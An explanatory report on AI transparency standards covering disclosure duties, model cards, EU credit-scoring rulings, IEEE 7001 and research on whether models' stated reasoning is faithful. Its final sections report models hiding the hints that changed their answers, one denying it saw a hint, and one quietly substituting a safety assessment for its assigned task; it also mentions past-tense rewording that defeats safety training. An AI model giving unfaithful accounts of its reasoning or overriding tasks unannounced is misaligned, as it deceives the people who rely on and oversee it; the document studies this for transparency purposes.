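# Standards for AI model transparency: what developers must disclose about explanations, training, safety tests and security

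## What a transparency standard asks for, and who receives the information

A transparency standard for artificial intelligence is a law, code, technical standard or pledge that sets out what the developer of an AI model must disclose about it, in what form and to whom. Most recent ones concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The few firms that make these models know far more about them than the people who use, buy or regulate them, and transparency standards are meant to narrow that gap. Some require a reason for a single decision, while others require a summary of the training data or the results of safety tests.

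### What there is to disclose

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers connect simple processing units in layers, run examples through them, and use an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake, instead of writing the model's rules by hand. These connection strengths are called weights, and a large model has billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight" models, while others keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

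Training data are the examples a model learns from, and they come from crawled websites, licensed archives, paid workers and the output of other models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). AI21 Labs, for example, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what developers disclose (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models for closer scrutiny. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) regard such thresholds as crude but hard to do without. The thresholds have also become cruder because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers now improve models by using more compute when the models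 run, which a training threshold doesn't count.

People usually use a model as part of a system that includes filters, an interface and other software. Test results can differ between the model alone and the full system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights. Fable blocks many requests about biology and cyberattacks, while Mythos, which only vetted partners can use, does not. A score for one can be badly wrong for the other, so the card has to state which product Anthropic tested for each result.

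Explainability, interpretability and documentation are easy to confuse. If an AI system rejects a job applicant, explainability is the degree to which someone can give that applicant accurate and usable reasons. Interpretability is the study of the model's internal workings to find out how it arrived at the rejection. Documentation is the written record of how the developer built and tested the model. A developer could publish every dataset and test score without knowing why the model rejected this applicant. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and that the available interpretability methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. A rule that requires explanations of a large model may therefore require information the developer does not have. Published documentation reflects this gap. *AI Transparency Atlas*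 (2025) reviewed 100 model descriptions on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture but over 80% had nothing on interpretability.

Transparency standards cover four subjects, though seldom all in one document: why a system gave a particular output, how the developer built the model, how it tested the model for safety, and how it secures the model against theft and tampering. Questions about how a model was built are mostly about its data. Bommasani and colleagues give four reasons to ask them: the data's owners may not have consented, the data may contain child sexual abuse material, an attacker may have planted poisoned examples, or one developer may have bought exclusive rights. They also want readers to learn how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricts what they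 can disclose, because the public may take the existence of a test as an assurance of safety. On security, outsiders often cannot tell whether a leading developer even watches for theft by its own staff.

Bommasani and colleagues add downstream impact, meaning who uses a model, for what, and what harm results. Developers got their lowest score, 15%, in this area in the 2024 edition of the index. The standards address it mostly by requiring incident reports.

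### Five audiences, five versions

Suppose testers find, shortly before release, that a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin but answers if the question is put in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this rephrasing got past models' safety training. Who should be told about the weakness, and what should they be told?

The public can use the general finding that rewording a prompt sometimes defeats the safeguards, along with how often this happens and whether the developer has fixed it. Publishing the exact wording would help attackers more than readers while it still works. Bommasani and colleagues likewise hold that general risks can be public, while a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can repair it. That group includes the downstream provider, a company that builds a product on the model and could add its own filter if it knew the pattern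 in time. It can also include rival developers, since a prompt that breaks one model often breaks others.

A regulator needs the full result and the developer's reasons for releasing the model anyway, because it may have to judge those reasons. An auditor, an outside body that checks whether a developer does what it claims in its documents, needs the test scripts, the transcripts and enough access to rerun the test. It can't rely on the developer's summary, because that is what it has to check. An affected person, such as someone harmed by the toxin, wants to know whether the system failed in their case and where to seek a remedy, and has little use for failure rates.

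*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists four disclosures under the EU AI Act for general-purpose models: technical documentation, usage information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

A drawback of separate versions is that somebody decides what the public version leaves out. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say in what outside evaluators may publish, arguing that findings could reveal trade secrets. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot build the trust that public disclosure can. Bommasani and colleagues would often give priority to public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently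 the first to notice harm. The security reason for withholding a weakness ends once the fix has shipped, but a trade-secret claim has no such end date and can keep information out of the public version permanently.

### Who writes the standards

The force of a standard depends on its author and on what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Kind | Who writes it | What follows a breach | Example |
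|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Fines or court orders, if an authority acts | EU AI Act |
| Code of practice | Experts and officials, usually under a statute; companies choose whether to sign | Loss of a ready way to show compliance with the statute | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | Committees at bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, or IEEE, an engineers' association | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires conformity | IEEE 7001 |
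| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often together with governments | Bad publicity | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) |
| Published index | Researchers | A low score | Foundation Model Transparency Index |

The rows overlap, because a pledge can become law. Developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required large developers to do so. The law also requires transparency reports and reports of critical incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists it as the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A disclosure standard can also be kept from the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House planned to show its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced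 models only to participating companies. Outsiders who can't read the framework can't check whether a company follows it.

### From two pages to three hundred

AI transparency paperwork was first modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documents for the datasets on which developers train and test models. Its questions cover why a dataset was created, how the data were collected and cleaned, and how the dataset will be distributed and maintained. Dataset creators were meant to read the questions before collecting any data, while the answers could still change the work, so Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the form. They also conceded that a datasheet does not prove what is in the dataset, which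 has been a problem for disclosure rules ever since.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to finished models. It proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections, from basic details and intended uses to ethical considerations and caveats. The main part was a table of test results broken down by group, to expose failures that a single average would hide. Gebru and colleagues describe one such failure, in which three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for a wide readership, including people affected by a model, who might use its card to pursue a remedy. But they made two allowances that have persisted: details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and a card should not force a company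 to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Model cards are common but usually short. About 67% of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face have a card, and the median card is about 238 words long, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The largest developers moved toward broader, more detailed documents. Meta introduced system cards in 2022, arguing that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Anthropic's June 2026 card is more than 300 pages long and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, whether the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, and the model's welfare. Its changelog lists corrections, including a change in the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also refers to a card for that newer model.

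Model cards have changed in purpose as well as length. Bias and integrity tests were nearly the whole purpose of the 2019 proposal, but they take up five pages of Anthropic's card. The card covers training data and process in four short paragraphs, which describe the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

### The argument for disclosure

The case for requiring these disclosures depends on three premises: outsiders lack information that bears on their decisions, disclosure supplies it, and someone who receives it can act on it. If any premise is false, a standard produces little besides documents. The following sections test each premise against rulings, laws, codes and incidents.

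Evidence for the first is strong. Wan and colleagues found that the average score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and that training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour because it partly reflects new indicators and newly included companies. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

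The second premise is weaker, because a disclosure can be true and still give the reader almost no information. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, compares two model cards from Meta. The card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with percentages, while the one for LLaMA 2 mentioned a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA observes that when every developer picks its own format, a reader cannot "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". A fixed set of questions helps. When companies were first asked to submit reports for the index, in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But a developer may still not know the answer to a question, or may give a false one. Bommasani and colleagues recall that oil companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public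 that the science was uncertain, and they conclude that disclosure needs independent checking.

Little research examines whether people act on disclosures. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, which is some evidence that developers read them when choosing a model. The finding doesn't show whether a rejected applicant or a regulator can act on a card, and researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards were not serving users or affected communities. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that takes the place of reform.

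Opponents of disclosure mostly argue that it would reveal trade secrets, expose security weaknesses, compel speech and slow work. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry could be much more open before it had to sacrifice anything else. They argue that companies already have much of the information, competitors already know some of it, and the sensitive part can go to government alone. IBM's score of 95 in the 2025 index gives this argument some support, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which arguably have more to lose from imitation, are in a middle group that averaged 36.

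## The Dun and Bradstreet ruling: a legal right to an explanation

Europe's leading judgment on explanations concerns a credit score, a far older and usually simpler product than the models behind ChatGPT. A mobile-phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that rating, it cited trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation, and that a company can't decide for itself which parts to withhold as trade secrets.

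### What the company told its customer

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

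Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal she was trying to understand. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that the company had broken the law. CK still got nothing further, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that the company had already done enough.

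CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed four things: the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (applicants aged 31 and 34, for example, might fall into one interval). The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the law requires, whether the customer must be able to verify what she receives, and what happens when the material contains trade secrets or other people's data.

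### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU argued mainly from purpose, reasoning that the right to contest a decision would be worth little without a right to understand the reasons for it. It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and what it produced in the person's own case. The wording of the GDPR had left this open because it mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights.

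A company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation, which is too long and too hard to follow. If the Vienna court confirms that the score CK received differed from the profile behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain that profile, because it is the one "actually applied".

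The judges did not adopt the expert's list or require an explanation detailed enough for a customer to recompute her score. She can check her personal data for errors under another part of Article 15, but if she suspects that the company has misdescribed its method, she needs an authority or a court to investigate.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. This may turn out to be the most demanding part of the ruling, because a bank that used a large, opaque model to refuse loans would still have to explain those refusals to its customers. Under the judgment, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The company can find this out by changing an input and running the system again, without understanding the system's internal workings.

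### A worked score

A hypothetical operator scores its own applicants on years of credit history (H), missed payments in the past three years (M) and credit applications in the past twelve months (A). It accepts anyone who scores at least 500.

S = 500 + 8H − 60M − 15A

An applicant with five years of history, one missed payment and two recent applications scores 500 + 40 − 60 − 30 = 450, and the operator refuses her. If it answers her questions by sending the line above, she learns very little. She doesn't know what the letters stand for, which figures the operator entered for her or where the cut-off lies. A letter that would probably satisfy the ruling could be quite short:

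> We refused your application because you scored 450 and we require 500. We used three facts about you. Your five years of credit history raised your score. One missed payment, in March 2025, and two credit applications in the past year lowered it. The missed payment counted most. Without it, you would have scored 510 and we would have accepted you. Without the two applications, you would have scored 480 and we would still have refused you. If any of these facts is wrong, or you would like a member of staff to review the decision, you can reply to this letter.

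If the missed payment belongs to a previous tenant at her address, she can now reverse the decision by correcting that one record, without wasting time disputing the applications.

With only three inputs, giving her the formula with a key, her own figures and the cut-off would be nearly as useful as telling her what would have changed the result. Statements about what would have changed the result are more useful when a system has hundreds of inputs, but then the company has to choose which changes to mention. The operator above could truthfully have told her that twelve years of credit history would have got her accepted, without mentioning the missed payment. It is also unclear what counts as one change when a language model assesses a job applicant's covering letter. The same difficulty affects attempts to grade explanations, such as IEEE 7001.

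A further complication in CK's case was that the scoring company and the operator were separate businesses. A credit bureau knows its own weights but may not know its client's cut-off. If it doesn't, it can tell a customer how many points she lost for a missed payment, but not whether she would have got the contract if she had paid on time.

### Who decides what is secret

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because of that, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit score could well qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

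The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because it decides in advance what must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's and can order full or partial disclosure. The GDPR binds the staff of these authorities to professional secrecy, so submitting the company's method does not make it public. Secrecy can limit what the customer receives, but it can't justify refusing her everything. The dispute is over one customer's explanation, whereas in *xAI v. Bonta* an American developer used trade-secret arguments against an entire disclosure statute.

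Companies could still object that explanations let applicants game a score, and the invented letter does tell people how to raise theirs. For missed payments this is harmless, because people improve their score by paying bills on time, which is what the operator wants. But someone in financial trouble could also stop applying for credit for a year, gain 30 points and be no safer as a customer. The objection is therefore strong for inputs that people can easily change without changing the risk they pose, but weak for facts already on record.

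Copying is a real risk for a score this small. A rival that guesses the formula is a simple sum can work out from the letter that a missed payment takes off 60 points and an application 15. It could work out the rest from a second letter, sent to someone with a different length of credit history. But the operator could leave out the scores and say only which changes would have reversed the refusal. The rival would then learn much less, and the applicant would lose little. An authority or court can order such cuts once it has seen the material, whereas under the Austrian rule the applicant might have received nothing. A large bureau's score is also harder to reconstruct, and a rival that reconstructed it would still lack the bureau's records on the people it wanted to score.

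Since spring 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, has been moving its clients to a new score based on twelve criteria, which it promotes as more transparent. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, doubts that the criteria are as transparent as SCHUFA suggests. Still, SCHUFA would be unlikely to advertise openness about its criteria if it expected that openness to ruin its business. The new score has been in use for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether applicants will learn to game it.

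Delay is a more serious weakness of case-by-case weighing. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Even after the ruling, the national court still has to decide the case, as the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes.

### How courts have applied the ruling

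Two months after the judgment, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a credit bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not excuse it from doing so. But Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, wrote that most German civil courts had kept to their old case law and defended it with new arguments.

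On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that one claimant had received a table in which his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank. SCHUFA had graded each type of data about him from "++" to "–" without explaining the differences. The BGH found this inadequate when a score has in effect decided someone's contract. SCHUFA must then explain the criteria behind its grades, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as the jumps between scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

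However, they found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically sound a score is. A borrower may therefore learn that she was refused a loan because of a missed payment, but not how well missed payments predict default. To find that out, she would need the kind of test results that model documentation is supposed to contain.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, at least for now. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier SCHUFA case, in 2023, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox puts it in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered disclosure without asking whether the scores had harmed the claimants. The BGH considered that question essential and sent the cases back.

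Customers seldom know how a bank used their score, so the BGH also made it easier to prove that the score was decisive. If a bureau sent a score to a company, and the company made an adverse decision around the same time, the court will presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. Pfitzer notes that six higher regional courts had required more from claimants.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a concrete decision but did not apply any such presumption. The case concerned a man who had asked a credit bureau for his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had checked his credit two years earlier, and the lower court thought it enough that the score could have influenced how the company treated him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that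 any particular decision had affected him, which left his request unresolved after five years.

Hubrig objects that the BGH has turned a right of citizens to scrutinise scoring into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The national courts' reading fits the purpose of the right better, since the CJEU derived it mainly from the need to contest a decision, and without a decision there is nothing to contest. But Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making, which leaves some room for a wider reading. Hubrig is also right about the practical effect, because a journalist or a careful borrower can't use this right to find a flaw in a score before it hurts anyone.

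### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right also does not cover many decisions in which a human plays a real part, such as when a loan officer weighs the score against the rest of the file before refusing a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, whether or not a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

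Annex III includes systems used for hiring, education, policing, migration and assessing creditworthiness. It also lists critical infrastructure, which Article 86 excludes. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a screening tool built on a general-purpose model would owe her an explanation, although the tool's maker and the model's developer know far more about how it works. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a case like CK's remains under the GDPR.

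The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the postponement as one of "requirements for high-risk AI systems". Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on enforcement and remedies, and is not one of those requirements. On that reading, people have had the right since August 2026. A deployer could reply that Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. If Article 6 does not yet apply, there is arguably no high-risk system for anyone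 to ask about before December 2027. Even if people already have the right, deployers will find it harder to give good explanations until then, because the postponed requirements include the technical documentation and instructions that system makers must prepare. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

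## IEEE 7001: grading explanations, and the difficulty with language models

The CJEU gave people a right to an explanation but no scale for judging how good an explanation is. The engineers' association IEEE had published such a scale three years earlier. Its standard IEEE 7001, which is free to read (IEEE, 2022), grades a machine's transparency from 0 to 5, with a separate grade for each group of people who may need to understand the machine. The scale works adequately for robots but badly for language models, because they can produce a fluent reason for anything they do, and experiments show that the reason often leaves out what changed the answer.

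### How the grades work

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the reasoning behind the standard, then still a draft. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form the recipient can use. The standard covers anything that makes its own decisions in response to data, including vehicles, toys, chatbots and loan software.

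It distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These are the levels for two of the groups, abridged and worded for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
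| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

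Winfield and colleagues listed level 5 for users as undefined. The wording in the table comes from a later draft, which Schor, Norval and colleagues used in *Mind The Gap* (2024), a study of designers. They found no significant differences between that draft and the published standard in the parts they needed.

For the public, level 1 requires a machine to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 requires it to show where its sensors are and what data it keeps. For certifiers, level 1 requires documents on how the maker tested the system. Higher levels can require a simulation, the source code, or everything needed to repeat the tests, including details of the training data if the system learns. For lawyers, the requirements cover the company as well as the product. Level 1 requires certified quality management, level 2 an assessment of ethical risks, level 3 a process of ethical governance,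 and level 4 a complete audit trail for all of these.

At each level, an assessor decides yes or no whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered in 2021 and deliberately set some higher levels beyond the technology of the time. The levels for investigators build on one another, but those for users do not, so a maker can offer the simulation required at level 2 without writing the manual required at level 1.

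A company can use the scale to specify how transparent a product must be before designing it, or to assess how transparent it is afterwards. Winfield and colleagues illustrate specification with nextVac, a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals. The company aims for level 3 for investigators and records that it will go no higher because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn. They illustrate assessment with RoboTED, a talking teddy bear that reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the remaining groups. Its grade for investigators depends on a data recorder, which the toy lacked until a risk assessment recommended one.

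A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A company could therefore include a manual with its product and call the product compliant. Winfield and colleagues regard a bare claim of compliance as misleading and want the company to report its grade for every group, with evidence. How high each grade should be depends on how much harm the system could do. IEEE also has a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

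### Grading a care robot

Suppose a robot in a care home reminds residents to take their medicine and calls a nurse when someone falls. It comes with a manual. If a resident asks why it has just entered her room, it replies that she missed her two o'clock tablet. It has no simulation and can't answer hypothetical questions, so a resident who wants to know what it would do if she fell has to look in the manual. It reaches levels 1 and 3 for users.

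The robot films its surroundings for investigators and logs its sensor readings, the commands it receives and its movements. It also logs every high-level decision and the reason for it, but in the maker's own file format. Level 3 requires an open or industry standard, so the robot stays at level 2, the same grade as a robot that records no reasons. An investigator would surely find the reasons more useful than a standard format. The maker could hardly have done better in 2021, since no such logging standard existed for robots in general, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledged. The grade alone is a poor guide here, which is a good argument for publishing the evidence with it.

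Designers have found the levels hard to apply. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one level and one scenario from the standard's appendices, about either video moderation or credit scoring. Four interviewees found the level appropriate, seven did not, and eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions. A software engineer with 30 years' experience said he could not tell whether he had met level 1, which requires "accessible information".

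The sample was small, and most of the interviewees worked in France. The standard also isn't meant to be a design manual. But if an experienced engineer can't tell whether a system meets a level, the level is not "testable" in the way the standard describes. The standard may be easier to apply to physical robots. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment whose designers based a service robot's transparency features on the standard. They gave people more information during the interaction and added gestures and signs.

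### Vocabulary, methods and principles

Three other documents address some of the same topics without setting requirements of this kind. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 12792, names and defines the items that a disclosure might contain. It sorts them into four layers: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the model inside it, and the datasets. The entries for models include the computing hardware, the cost of computation and the developer's chosen training settings. The British Standards Institution's catalogue classes ISO/IEC 12792 under "Vocabularies". A shared vocabulary would help with a problem that NTIA found in Meta's model cards, which was that readers couldn't tell whether Meta was concealing information or didn't have it. But a developer could adopt every definition and still leave the entries blank. One of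 the document's stated aims is to serve as a basis for later standards, which could make some of the entries compulsory.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), or TS 6254, is a guide to methods. It describes what developers, auditors, regulators and affected people want from explanations, and techniques that might provide it. Some techniques use models simple enough to read directly, some analyse an opaque model from outside, and others have the system write a rationale as an extra output, which is roughly what a chatbot does when asked to explain an answer. An annex covers concerns and limitations. The two ISO/IEC documents cost 181 and 204 Swiss francs, so members of the public have to pay to read their definitions of transparency terms.

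The most useful idea for judging language models comes from *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The paper proposes that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs ("explanation") that its audience can understand ("meaningful") and that correctly reflect how it produced those outputs ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also recognise cases it can't handle ("knowledge limits"). For example, a program for identifying birds should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple.

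Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the principles of explanation and meaningfulness by giving reasons that are clear and sensible but false. Only the principle of explanation accuracy rules this out, and in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to measure accuracy. Developers don't have to follow the principles, which NIST offers only for systems intended or required to be explainable.

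### A chatbot that explains itself

Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today any chatbot will respond to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" without extra engineering, and one that displays its reasoning while it works comes close to level 5. An assessor who checks only whether these functions exist would have to give chatbots very high grades.

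But the standard's definition of transparency also requires honest information about causes. An assessor who takes that seriously has to check whether the model's answers are true, and if nobody can show that they are, the model doesn't get past level 2. The same problem affects level 4 for investigators. A developer can easily log a model's prompts, outputs and written reasoning, but the log contains the reasons for the model's decisions only if the written reasoning is accurate.

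Sometimes the function is missing altogether. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested how models responded to prompts that asked for their reasoning. GPT-5 gave an answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 such prompts, which no other model in the comparison did. The rate is partly an artefact, because the researchers derived this category of response from GPT-5's replies.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

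Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether it changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Anthropic researchers ran the best-known version in 2025. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that had used a hint acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier research in which a model used a hint in a question but denied seeing one.

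Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. In the 10,276 cases where this happened, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options, rarely worked, so Young left it out of the comparison below.

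| What the prompt told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| A data tag marked this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

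The average was 69.7%, and scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The models were most likely to omit influences that are common in offices. For example, if a recruiter pastes a covering letter into a chatbot with a note saying that a senior partner has doubts about the candidate, the chatbot may well write a rejection that discusses only the letter.

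These figures are higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Young's alternative method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to a panel of three models, raised the average to 82.6%. It gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B 98.9%, the highest of the twelve models, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had given it 68.3%, in seventh place.

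Users often see less than the researchers did. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young believes the models suppress the admission, but that seems too strong, since the prompts told them to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced it. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer. Some companies hide the reasoning, which also makes it harder for rivals to copy. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 returns its reasoning in encrypted form, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide only summaries, which can be unfaithful to the reasoning.

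Other methods have found similar gaps. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways under two conditions. The two reasoning texts were still 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed noticeably when its answer did. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiments, because two texts about the same person will resemble each other whatever they conclude.

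An omission is especially hard to spot when the reasoning looks responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models source documents that conflicted with what they had been trained to favour. GPT-4o typically failed by discussing the documents' structure without mentioning that it was overriding the task. Claude Sonnet tended to replace the task with a safety assessment, and readers who had not seen the original instruction could not detect the change. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning classed as faithful. All of these were older models.

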